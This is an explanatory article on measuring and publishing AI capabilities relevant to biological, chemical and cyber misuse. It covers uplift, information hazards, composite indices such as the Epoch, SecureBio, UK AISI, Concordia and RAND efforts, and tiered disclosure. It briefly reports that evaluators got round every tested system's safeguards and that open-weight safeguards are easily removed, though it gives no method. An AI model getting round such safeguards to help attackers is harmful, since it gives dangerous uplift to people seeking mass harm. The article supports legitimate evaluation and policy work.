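# Indicators of misuse-relevant AI capabilities and how to publish them safely

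## Misuse-relevant capabilities, indicators and information hazards

Indicators of misuse-relevant AI capabilities are measurements, repeated over time, of how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform tasks that would help someone cause serious deliberate harm. The harms considered here involve biological weapons, chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers all produce these measurements, mostly by scoring AI systems on sets of test tasks. Officials can use the scores to decide when to demand stronger protection and where to spend money on defence. But the scores can also help an attacker choose which AI system to use, so people who agree that the measurements should continue still disagree about how much to publish.

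### Dual-use capabilities

Most misuse-relevant capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A harmless example from biology is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counts it among a family of programs that already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy. Drug designers want better predictions of how molecules behave, and a person with bad intentions could want them too.

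In cybersecurity, the clearest case is finding flaws in software. A company looks for flaws in its own programs to repair them, and an intruder looks for the same flaws to get in. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and it would have found the same share whether a defender or an attacker was running it.

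Work in this field often discusses general-purpose language models and specialised biological AI tools. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very broad data and can answer questions or write code on almost any subject. Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and do jobs like designing proteins. Halstead worries that chatbots might lower the skill a person needs to do harm, and that some biological tools might exceed what any scientist can do today.

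The difference matters for measurement. A handful of companies build the leading language models, and the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to its ability. Many research groups in many countries build biological tools, and Halstead thinks it is an open question whether computation is a good guide to the ability of those tools. Evaluators often "red-team" a chatbot by trying to get unacceptable answers from it, mostly to check whether it will repeat things that experts already know. Red-teaming a biological tool might produce dangerous information that nobody had before, and confirming that the output was real could require a hazardous experiment.

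The boundary is also getting blurrier because language models can now operate some specialised biological tools for users who ask for a result in plain English. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, and no clear answer on how it affects the overall danger.

Biosecurity rules have often relied on lists of named pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should test for capabilities instead, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic. They grant that a list sets a clear boundary and makes a rule easy to follow, but they argue that it cannot keep up with a changing technology and gives people a false sense of security about whatever is not on it.

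### Capability, uplift, access and risk

People often run four different quantities together when they talk about how dangerous an AI system is.

*Capability* is what a system can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Evaluators usually measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems. If the real task would be dangerous or illegal to set, they choose a *proxy task*, a safer task on which success should correlate with success on the hazardous one. Bengio and colleagues give culturing low-risk bacteria as an example.

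*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. For a task that a person either completes or doesn't, one can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing tools and AI}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing tools})$$

Suppose 20 people in 100 can finish a task with a search engine, and 30 in 100 can finish it with a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is ten percentage points, regardless of its benchmark score. That figure also depends on who the people are. Bengio and colleagues report an ongoing debate about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly lets novices attempt what they otherwise could not, so an uplift figure means little unless readers know whom the researchers recruited. Few uplift trials exist because they are expensive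 and run into legal limits.

*Access* covers who can use a system and with what *safeguards*, meaning measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. The company can't enforce these safeguards on an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Halstead points out that users can generally remove them easily and cheaply. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

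*Risk* is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. It depends on all of the above and on many factors unrelated to AI, including how many people want to do harm, what money and equipment they have, and how good the defences are.

These quantities can change independently. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one language model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This finding is about capability, and it leaves open how much a given person would gain from the model over a search engine, whether the public version would answer, and whether anyone who wants to do harm is in a position to use the answer. Developers can also change access without changing the underlying capability. Adding a filter restricts access, while releasing the model's parameters expands it more or less permanently.

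Companies still have to act on capability results, since those are what they have. Several have set *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. In practice, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold may be enough to trigger that protection. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with the stronger protection switched on because, although tests had not shown that the models had crossed the threshold, the companies could not rule it out.

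### Indicators and why governments want them

An *indicator* is a quantity that people measure over time as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. For example, nobody can observe the price level directly, so statisticians estimate inflation by tracking the cost of a basket of goods, and central banks act on the result.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the early case for treating AI this way in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard for such a fast-moving field. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is measuring continually to detect changes. For example,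 a single test shows that a system can find software flaws, while a series of tests can show that AI for attacking software is improving faster than AI for defending it. In that case, they suggested, a government might put more money into defence.

They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between companies and officials would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. Meanwhile, private firms would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

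Their paper takes conflicting positions on confidentiality. In a footnote, they said they did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal property; officials would test what any customer could buy. Yet in discussing security they accepted that some monitoring would rely on classified data, or on companies sharing information with governments in private. The conflict has since become more serious, because a government that tests only products on sale learns about a dangerous system after its release. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, calling for developers to be required to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblowers to have legal protection. Otherwise, it argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed. The same paper concedes that benchmarks, which it wants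 governments to rely on, often fail to capture important capabilities.

A *composite indicator* combines several indicators into one score or rating under a stated rule, which makes it useful to readers such as ministers, who will not read forty benchmark tables. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compares economies and policies. The handbook grew out of rankings of countries on matters such as industrial competitiveness and innovation. The OECD holds that interpreting a composite is much easier than looking for a common trend across many separate indicators, but warns that users often misread a composite when they cannot see how it was built.

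Problems with a composite index usually start with the weights, because the components have no common unit and there is no obviously right way to combine them. Suppose an index has two parts, a cyber score that rises from 40 to 60 in a year and a biology score that stays at 80. With equal weights, the index rises from 60 to 70. If biology counts three times as much as cyber, it rises from 70 to 75. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the headline number would draw different conclusions from each about how fast capabilities are growing.

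Benchmarks also become *saturated* over time, meaning that leading systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them. The index-builder then has to add harder tests while keeping new scores comparable with earlier ones. One remedy is *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale, so that two systems can be compared even if they have not taken all the same tests.

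Whittlestone and Clark hoped that published indexes would also change behaviour. If a government ranked AI products by fairness, companies would compete for the top places and buyers would make better choices. The argument works because people want AI products to be fairer. But if AI systems were ranked by how much they could help an attacker, attackers would be most interested in the systems at the top.

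### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished six ways in which information can carry such a risk, and their relevance to an AI index varies widely.

A *data hazard* is a risk from specific information, such as the blueprint of a weapon. In an index, that information is in the test questions and especially in the correct answers. A question set that can identify a dangerously capable system might also help people learn the dangerous material if published with its answer key. An index that publishes only scores avoids most of this risk.

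An *idea hazard* can arise without detailed information. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. Announcing that an AI system has completed some class of harmful task for the first time is such a demonstration, even without an explanation of how the system did it.

An index can hardly avoid creating an *attention hazard*, which arises when publicity points people to an idea or option they would otherwise have neglected, even if the facts were already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces an enormous search, and anyone who singles out the potent options does part of that search for him. An index of dangerous capabilities is meant to sort options by potency. The survey mentioned above covered 375 biological tools, so a published list of the ten most worrying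 would cut a stranger's search by 97%. Halstead thinks that if governments review what scientists have already published about biological tools, they should not share the review publicly, even though it would discover nothing new.

Hiding information clumsily can create the same hazard. An adversary who notices the concealment, for example from a conspicuous blank in a table of results, may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

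Bostrom's other three types matter less here. A *signalling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender. A high score on a test of dangerous ability also advertises a powerful product, so a company has some reason to welcome it. A *template hazard* comes from providing something to imitate, and a full account of how a skilled team got the best performance from a model could be one. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented, since a vivid scenario can provoke states of mind that a table of figures would not.

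This is not a case for secrecy, and Bostrom did not offer it as one. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. He noted that restrictions on information have historically tended to serve special interests. Some hazards come from partial information, and the remedy for those is to release more. An index number published without its method may well be an example.

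*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies the argument to a field with real cases. It rejects the idea of a single scale from openness to secrecy, because both extremes can backfire. Openness can backfire when a warning reaches the wrong audience, and the paper cites two instances in which public alarm about biological weapons encouraged someone to pursue them. Secrecy can leave well-meaning people more likely to cause accidents and less able to prepare.

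In their most instructive case, a research team reported what it believed was a new type of toxin that existing antidotes would not neutralise. As a precaution, and with the journal's agreement, the team withheld the genetic data, which also kept it from most of the laboratories that might have developed a countermeasure. When other groups eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding, including the claim about antidotes. Withholding the data had delayed the correction of a mistaken assessment of the danger. Errors in an index's scores could likewise go uncorrected if it keeps its tests private.

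Lewis and colleagues add that the hazard of information depends on who might misuse it. If the only plausible attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy findings already, so publishing those adds little risk. If there are many unskilled attackers, even a finding that experts consider obvious may be one they would not have reached alone. It is better to decide what to publish before doing the work, because a public dispute over whether to suppress a result spreads it and signals that it is important. As a general rule, they favor disclosing information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. They wanted more options between full transparency and full secrecy, such as verifying who gets to see what.

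### Four views on what to publish

People who agree on that rule can still hold four different views about what an AI index should publish. Some favour publishing scores from private tests, so that everyone sees how AI systems perform and how that changes, while the test material stays secret. Others favour *tiered disclosure*, in which the public, trusted experts and responsible authorities receive different levels of detail. Those who want more openness think index-builders should publish enough about their data and methods for outsiders to check the scores, arguing that scores that can't be checked may be wrong or self-serving. The most cautious want developers and testers to report hazardous findings to governments in confidence and tell the public little or nothing about them.

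## The case for public scores from private tests

Supporters of publishing scores from private tests argue that a test's results can be shared without revealing its questions. For example, a chart could show that AI systems correctly answered 30% of the questions about a hazardous laboratory method one year and 60% the next. Readers would see how fast the systems are improving without learning anything about how to carry out the method.

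Supporters can add that attackers need the chart less than defenders do. An attacker who wonders whether a chatbot could help him can ask it. Hospitals, small software companies and most members of parliament cannot run such tests, and few will get a confidential briefing. Lewis and colleagues' rule, that disclosure should give good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones, therefore favours publishing the trend. The argument is weaker for a ranking of named products, which would shorten an attacker's search, but the trend can be published without naming products.

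Keeping test questions private protects the public and also helps keep the scores accurate. AI companies train language models on text from the internet, so once the questions circulate online, a model can score well because it was trained on the answers.

Regular public scores would also arrive sooner than the big expert reports. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the *International AI Safety Report*'s writers, acknowledges this problem. It cites a study in which leading systems' success rate on one kind of software-security test rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Readers of a yearly report would learn of a change like that only after it had happened.

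### SecureBio's biology index

In June 2026 SecureBio, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, opened a public dashboard of how AI systems score on biology tests that matter for biosecurity. It covers nine AI companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures. Some tests are sets of questions. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, specialists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Some newer tests require the system to work through a task by itself. SecureBio runs every system with identical settings so that differences in scores reflect the systems rather than how they were questioned.

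SecureBio concludes from the dashboard that leading systems have overtaken human experts on these tests and that their scores are still climbing. Cai, a SecureBio researcher, had earlier shown an audience a draft in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. It had one line for each biology test, including tests that other groups had written, and every line went up.

SecureBio is much more guarded about the questions. In a project note for a test of laboratory skills, it wrote that the test would not be open access, and that SecureBio might publish part of the test, grant access on conditions, or publish none of it. In the same note, SecureBio promised a peer-reviewed article with the methods and the performance of various language models.

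A system gets no marks for a question it refuses to answer, so a well-protected system can score below its ability. Before one system's release, SecureBio compared it with two others. Those two refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets but did better than the new system on the questions they answered. If a system refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, its raw score is 30% and its score corrected for refusals is 60%. The corrected score is the better estimate of ability, since a determined user may get past the refusals, but it will be too high if the refused questions were harder. On the dashboard, SecureBio reports the effectiveness of safeguards separately.

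The dashboard also has a composite score, the Bio Capabilities Index. It uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research institute Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out that method. Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems that Epoch scores, paid for the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

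### How the Epoch method works

The method rests on one formula for the score that a given AI system should get on a given benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a system's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 0.5. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a system from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

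The idea comes from item response theory. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already adapted it from school examinations to AI, treating AI systems as the pupils and tasks such as video games as the questions. There too, a system of ability 4 has an even chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 4. Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use each system's average score on a whole benchmark, because for many benchmarks nobody has released the question-by-question results.

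Take three benchmarks with difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, each with a slope of 1, and two systems with capabilities of 1 and 2. The formula gives these expected scores:

| System | Easy benchmark ($D = -1$) | Middle benchmark ($D = 1$) | Hard benchmark ($D = 3$) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| $C = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The second system is one unit more capable than the first, and it scores 7 points higher on the easy benchmark, 23 on the middle one and 15 on the hard one. Somebody who followed only the easy benchmark would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped, because that benchmark was close to saturation.

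In practice nobody knows the capabilities and difficulties in advance. The index-builder has only the scores and must estimate everything else from them, which is possible as long as the systems have some tests in common. Suppose the first system has taken only the easy and middle benchmarks, and the second only the middle and hard ones. Turning the formula round converts each score $s$ into a distance between system and benchmark:

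$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

The first system scored 0.50 on the middle benchmark, which puts it level with that benchmark. The second scored 0.73, which puts it one unit higher, so it is one unit more capable than the first. The first system's 0.88 on the easy benchmark puts that benchmark two units below the first system, and the second system's 0.27 on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark one unit above the second system. Both systems and all three benchmarks now have a position on one scale, even though neither system took every test.

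A plain average of the same four scores ranks the two systems in the wrong order. The first system averages 0.69 on the two tests it took and the second averages 0.50, because the second took harder tests. An average can also fall over time while systems improve. For example, if the best system last year had a capability of 1, an index with only the easy and middle benchmarks would have reported an average of 0.69. If the index's builders add the hard benchmark this year and the best system now has a capability of 2, the reported average drops to 0.65.

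Real data have many such gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802, so more than 80% were missing. They dropped every system with three or fewer scores, then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

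The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore picked one old benchmark and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Readers can compare gaps on this scale but not percentage changes, because percentages depend on where zero is set. A rise from 1 to 2 is an increase of 100%, but after adding 10 to everything, the same rise is from 11 to 12, or about 9%.

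On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best available system improved by about 0.55 units a year. Officials may care more about whether progress is accelerating than about the current level. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but they also raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. On real data, the same procedure estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their threshold of two. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to prompt a closer look, and it is too unreliable to justify an emergency measure.

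The method's biggest simplification is giving each system one number for all its skills. The formula still accounted for about 71% of the variation, on average, among benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that relies on images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A biology index covers a narrower range of skills, so one number should distort less there, though it also has fewer benchmarks, so the quirks of any one affect the result more.

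Two other weaknesses matter more for an index of dangerous abilities than for a general one. If somebody splits a benchmark in half and enters both halves, it counts twice without adding any information, so the result depends partly on which skills have many tests. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because so few systems have done well on them yet. Officials should therefore take little comfort from a wide gap between today's best system and the hardest test.

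### The AI Security Institute's trend lines

For its first two years, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it turned to public scores because AI was developing at an extraordinary pace and the public needed accessible data to cope with it.

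The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. To test scientific knowledge, the institute wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It also gave the questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These expert baselines help readers interpret a system's score, since few could otherwise tell whether 60% on a private biology test is impressive.

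In 2022 the systems scored about 40% below the expert baseline in biology, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above it. The experts also found the test very hard, and their baseline was only 38%. A score 60% above that is about 61%, so the best system still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

Most of the charts use lines that show the best score any system had achieved by each date. If four systems come out in turn and score 30, 45, 40 and 60, the line runs 30, 45, 45, 60. It can never fall, which suits the purpose, because a dangerous ability that one company has already released does not disappear when the next product is worse. The drawback is that a lucky score stays on the line until somebody beats it. To limit the role of luck, the institute generally ran every task ten times with every system, and it drew error bars where it could. A system that succeeds three times in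 ten gets 0.3 for that task, and the error bar depends on how much these results vary from task to task:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the task scores}}{\sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

On a test with 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or eight percentage points, so a gap of five points between two systems is weak evidence of a real difference.

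The charts do not name any system or company, because the institute wanted to show broad trends rather than compare products. It also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks. For one group of tests, which required systems to interpret images from laboratory work, it published the expert baselines of 42%, 48% and 64% and showed systems overtaking them in mid-2025. It identified the tasks only as anonymised, so readers cannot tell exactly what the systems can now do.

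The institute thinks its scores may understate what the systems can do. It often lacked the access needed to retrain them, and it did not always build the best supporting software around them. When its staff spent two weeks improving that software for one system, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. So the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum, and part of any rise may come from better testing.

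Leaving out the names removes a company's reason to compete, because nobody can find it on the chart. The institute gives up the better behaviour that Whittlestone and Clark hoped published indexes would bring, but it avoids showing attackers which models would be most useful to them. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a government body that can press companies in private.

A trend line also needs updating. The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but as of early October 2026 a second one does not seem to have appeared. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, but this describes the period up to 2025, and the current rate could be very different.

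### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025, covering systems from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. In each domain, Concordia gives a system a Capability Score, based on tests of potentially dangerous abilities, and a Safety Score, based on tests of its safeguards, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. It combines the two into a Risk Index, where highly capable, poorly protected systems do worst.

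In the year before that first report, the highest Risk Index that any system had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical risks. These percentages do not show which domain is the most dangerous. A 38% rise from 20 is less than 8 points, while a 17% rise from 60 is more than 10.

A good reason to combine capability with safeguards is that an attacker gets little from a highly capable system that refuses to help. A hypothetical score could multiply a system's capability, rated out of 100, by the share of harmful requests it answers. A system with a capability of 80 that refuses 90% of harmful requests would score 8, while one with a capability of 40 that refuses 40% would score 24. By this measure, the less capable system presents three times the risk. For a government that wants to know which products on sale today could help an attacker most, this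 score is more relevant than capability alone.

But safeguards can fail suddenly, leaving the system's abilities intact. The UK AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable system with no safeguards. If somebody published such a method for the first system in the example, its risk score would jump from 8 to 80. Improvements in safeguards can also hide growing capability. If the company raised the system's capability from 80 to 90 and its refusal rate from 90% to 95%, the score would fall from 8 to 4.5, and anyone watching only the index would think the danger had almost halved. For open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, the capability score is the better guide.

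Concordia also published the results of individual tests. Over a year, the top score rose 28% on a test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks (from 68.9 to 88.0), 66% on a test of exploiting software flaws (from 55.4 to 91.7), and 60% on a set of security contests (from 25 to 40). The cyber Risk Index rose 31%, but it also takes account of safeguards, so it need not match any of these increases. A reader who saw only the index would not know that practical skills had grown, in proportion, about twice as fast as knowledge.

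The 2025 figures are no longer current. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that version 2.0 of the platform was released on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and stated in its headline that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

Anyone who scores safeguards has to decide whether to name the systems that did badly, since a list of capable, weakly protected systems would help attackers. Epoch AI made its dataset on biological AI tools public, but researchers have to ask for the detailed information on safeguards (*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*).

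### When strength in one area hides weakness in another

Critics of composite scores mainly object that a high score in one area can cancel out a low score in another. Suppose an AI system scores 0.9 on one dangerous ability and 0.1 on another. Its arithmetic mean is 0.5, the same as for a system that scores 0.5 on both, although the two systems present different problems. For the first system, the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores' product) is 0.3, and the maximum is 0.9.

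The OECD handbook, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote, uses two imaginary countries to illustrate the problem. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, so the geometric mean reveals the first country's three low scores. It also gives the first country more credit for improving them, since one extra point on a weak indicator raises its geometric mean by 19%, while an extra point raises the second country's by only 4%. When a high score in one area shouldn't make up for a low score in another, the handbook recommends methods that allow no trade-off.

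The handbook's remedy for country rankings, the geometric mean, is meant to stop a good average from hiding a failure. In an index of dangerous abilities, where a higher score means more danger, the worry is that a moderate average will hide one extreme ability. The geometric mean makes that problem worse. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.3, while the arithmetic mean gives 0.5. An index that used it would therefore understate the danger of systems with the most uneven scores.

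The right rule depends on how the abilities lead to harm. If either ability alone is enough to cause a disaster, the index should use the maximum, because an attacker will use whichever one works. If an attacker needs both, the geometric mean is more suitable, because weakness in one ability gives some protection. An index can also combine the rules by taking the geometric mean within each route to harm and the maximum across routes. Suppose one route requires two abilities, on which a system scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a separate route requires two others, on which it scores 0.6 and 0.5. The geometric means are 0.30 and 0.55, so the overall score is 0.55. The second route is more worrying, even though the system's highest single score is for an ability in the first.

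Using the maximum as the index also has defects. If the higher of two scores stays at 0.9 while the other rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the index does not change, and the public misses a large increase. The maximum also depends on a single test, which may be badly made or already saturated.

The objection also applies to Epoch's method, even though it never takes an explicit average. If a system scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, the best-fitting capability predicts 0.5 on both, so the system gets the same rating as one that scored 0.5 on both. Only the prediction errors show that the system is lopsided, because the prediction is 0.4 too low on the first benchmark and 0.4 too high on the second. Anyone building a biology index with this method could publish those errors too, or at least check them for systems that do far better than expected on one dangerous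 skill.

Weights also cause disputes. The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones, whichever statistical technique produces them. If an index gives the same weight to each of eight biology tests and two cyber tests, biology makes up 80% of the result, even if nobody intended that. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, the index in effect counts it twice. When the handbook recalculated a United Nations index of technological achievement with five different sets of weights, South Korea's rank ranged from second to sixth on the same data.

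A composite index can be defended without claiming that its weights are correct. According to the OECD, the lack of an objective rule need not discredit a composite, provided that the whole process is transparent. An index with secret questions can largely meet that condition, because its formula and weights contain nothing hazardous and can be published. Its builders can also publish the overall score under several reasonable rules. If the score rises steeply under all of them, the choice of rule matters little to most governments, which mainly want to know how fast capabilities are changing.

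Publishers can also release the sub-scores. The handbook recommends breaking a composite into its parts so readers can see what drives the result, and SecureBio's dashboard shows the score on each test alongside the combined index. A minister can look at the headline number, and an adviser can see that one ability has advanced much faster than the rest. This answers most of the objection that strengths and weaknesses cancel out, but only for readers who look beyond the headline.

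The reply has a limit in this field that it does not have in economics, because the more finely an index divides its scores, the more it reveals about what AI systems can and can't do for an attacker. Separate lines for cyber, biology and chemistry, like those the AI Security Institute published, reveal little. Separate scores for every stage of a harmful project would show an attacker where AI could help him and where he would still need a human expert. An index-builder who wants to keep the benefits of public scores therefore has a strong reason to stop at broad categories.

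## The case for showing different readers different detail

A public index that reports only broad categories leaves some readers without the detail they need. Suppose a health ministry learns from a public chart that AI systems' biology scores have doubled in a year. The ministry can use the chart to ask for a bigger budget, but it can't tell which product caused the rise, whether the developer knows, or which of its own defences to strengthen first. The details that would answer those questions would also help an attacker.

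Supporters of tiered disclosure would give those details to the ministry but not to the public. They argue that the benefit of a detail depends on whether the reader can act on it. Voters, journalists and members of parliament can use the trend, but hardly anyone can do good with the name of a badly protected tool except its developer, a regulator who can press the developer, and a few laboratories able to test it. A private message would inform those readers just as well as a public web page, without giving would-be attackers a shortcut.

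The same reasoning counts against total secrecy. In the toxin case that Lewis and colleagues discuss, an intermediate level of access would have let other laboratories see the genetic data early if they agreed not to share it.

A restricted tier has to stay fairly small to be worth having. If each of $n$ readers has the same independent chance $q$ of leaking the material, then

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

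If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking a detail, the chance that it leaks is about 5% with 50 readers, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. Real readers differ in how careful they are, but a tier open to everyone with a respectable job is nearly public. Publishers therefore have to sort details by how many people need them.

### An index that withholds its names

The Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools already works roughly like this. Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the method into six steps.

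The team first defined eight categories of tool, ranging from protein engineering to vaccine design and the automation of experiments. It then searched for tools in all eight and found 1,131, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The team shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier of their field and picked 57 of them for full assessment.

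In the fourth step, the team surveyed when and where tools had appeared. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists came from 24. Most finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research.

In the fifth step, the team rated each finalist on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, meaning how finished the tool is and how easily people can get it. The last step combined the two ratings into one of three results. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as Red (high concern), 15 as Amber (case-by-case follow-up), and 29 as needing no immediate action.

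The rule for combining the capability and availability ratings affects how tools compare. Suppose both ratings run from 1 to 3. One tool gets 3 for capability and 1 for availability because only its makers can run it. Another gets 2 for capability and 3 for availability because anyone can download it. If the index multiplies the ratings, the tools score 3 and 6, so the second looks twice as worrying. If it uses the higher rating, both score 3. Under multiplication, the first tool's score would jump from 3 to 9 once its makers let anyone download it, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

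Readers can easily misuse the headline figure that 23% of the 57 rated tools were Red. The team chose those tools to cover different tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. They are not a random sample, so the figure doesn't give a sound estimate of how many of the 367 shortlisted tools are dangerous. The other 310 were never rated, so a tool's absence from the results doesn't show that it is safe.

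The team published a detailed rubric for judging capability but withheld the names of the finalists, so the public can see the categories, criteria and totals without learning which tools are Red. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret the omission as a deliberate precaution and follow it themselves, although they assembled a rough substitute for part of the list from public databases. The precaution makes sense because a list of the Red tools would be an attention hazard.

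The *International AI Safety Report* puts the share of Red tools that were open source at 61.5%, which works out at eight of the 13. Although anyone can download these tools, withholding their names still hides how they were ranked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an analysis that found no correlation between a tool's capability for misuse and its accessibility. The analysis appears to be the same exercise, though the review puts the number of tools at 1,107. If the finding holds, an attacker couldn't identify the worrying tools by looking for the ones that developers restrict. But the finding may be weak, because if it rests on the 57 rated tools, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

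Open release does weaken the case for tiers in another way, because, as Zakaria points out, nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it. An official who learns in confidence that an open-source tool is Red can still fund deeper testing, strengthen defences against what the tool does, and try to persuade the developer to release the next version more cautiously. But knowing privately which tools are Red is most useful when their developers still control them, which was true of a minority of the Red tools.

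### Keeping the ratings current

A rating made in 2025 may already be wrong, because a tool could go from Amber to Red without anybody changing its code. Zakaria argues that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI system that can plan, or builds it into a system that repeatedly improves designs by itself. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI companies, also warns that biological tools and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) may together create risks that neither poses alone.

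RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and plans to replace them with a continuously updated platform, the Risk Index Observatory. Automated web searches would eventually look for new tools in near real time. A specialised language model would then help with a first screening of each tool's technical description, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important.

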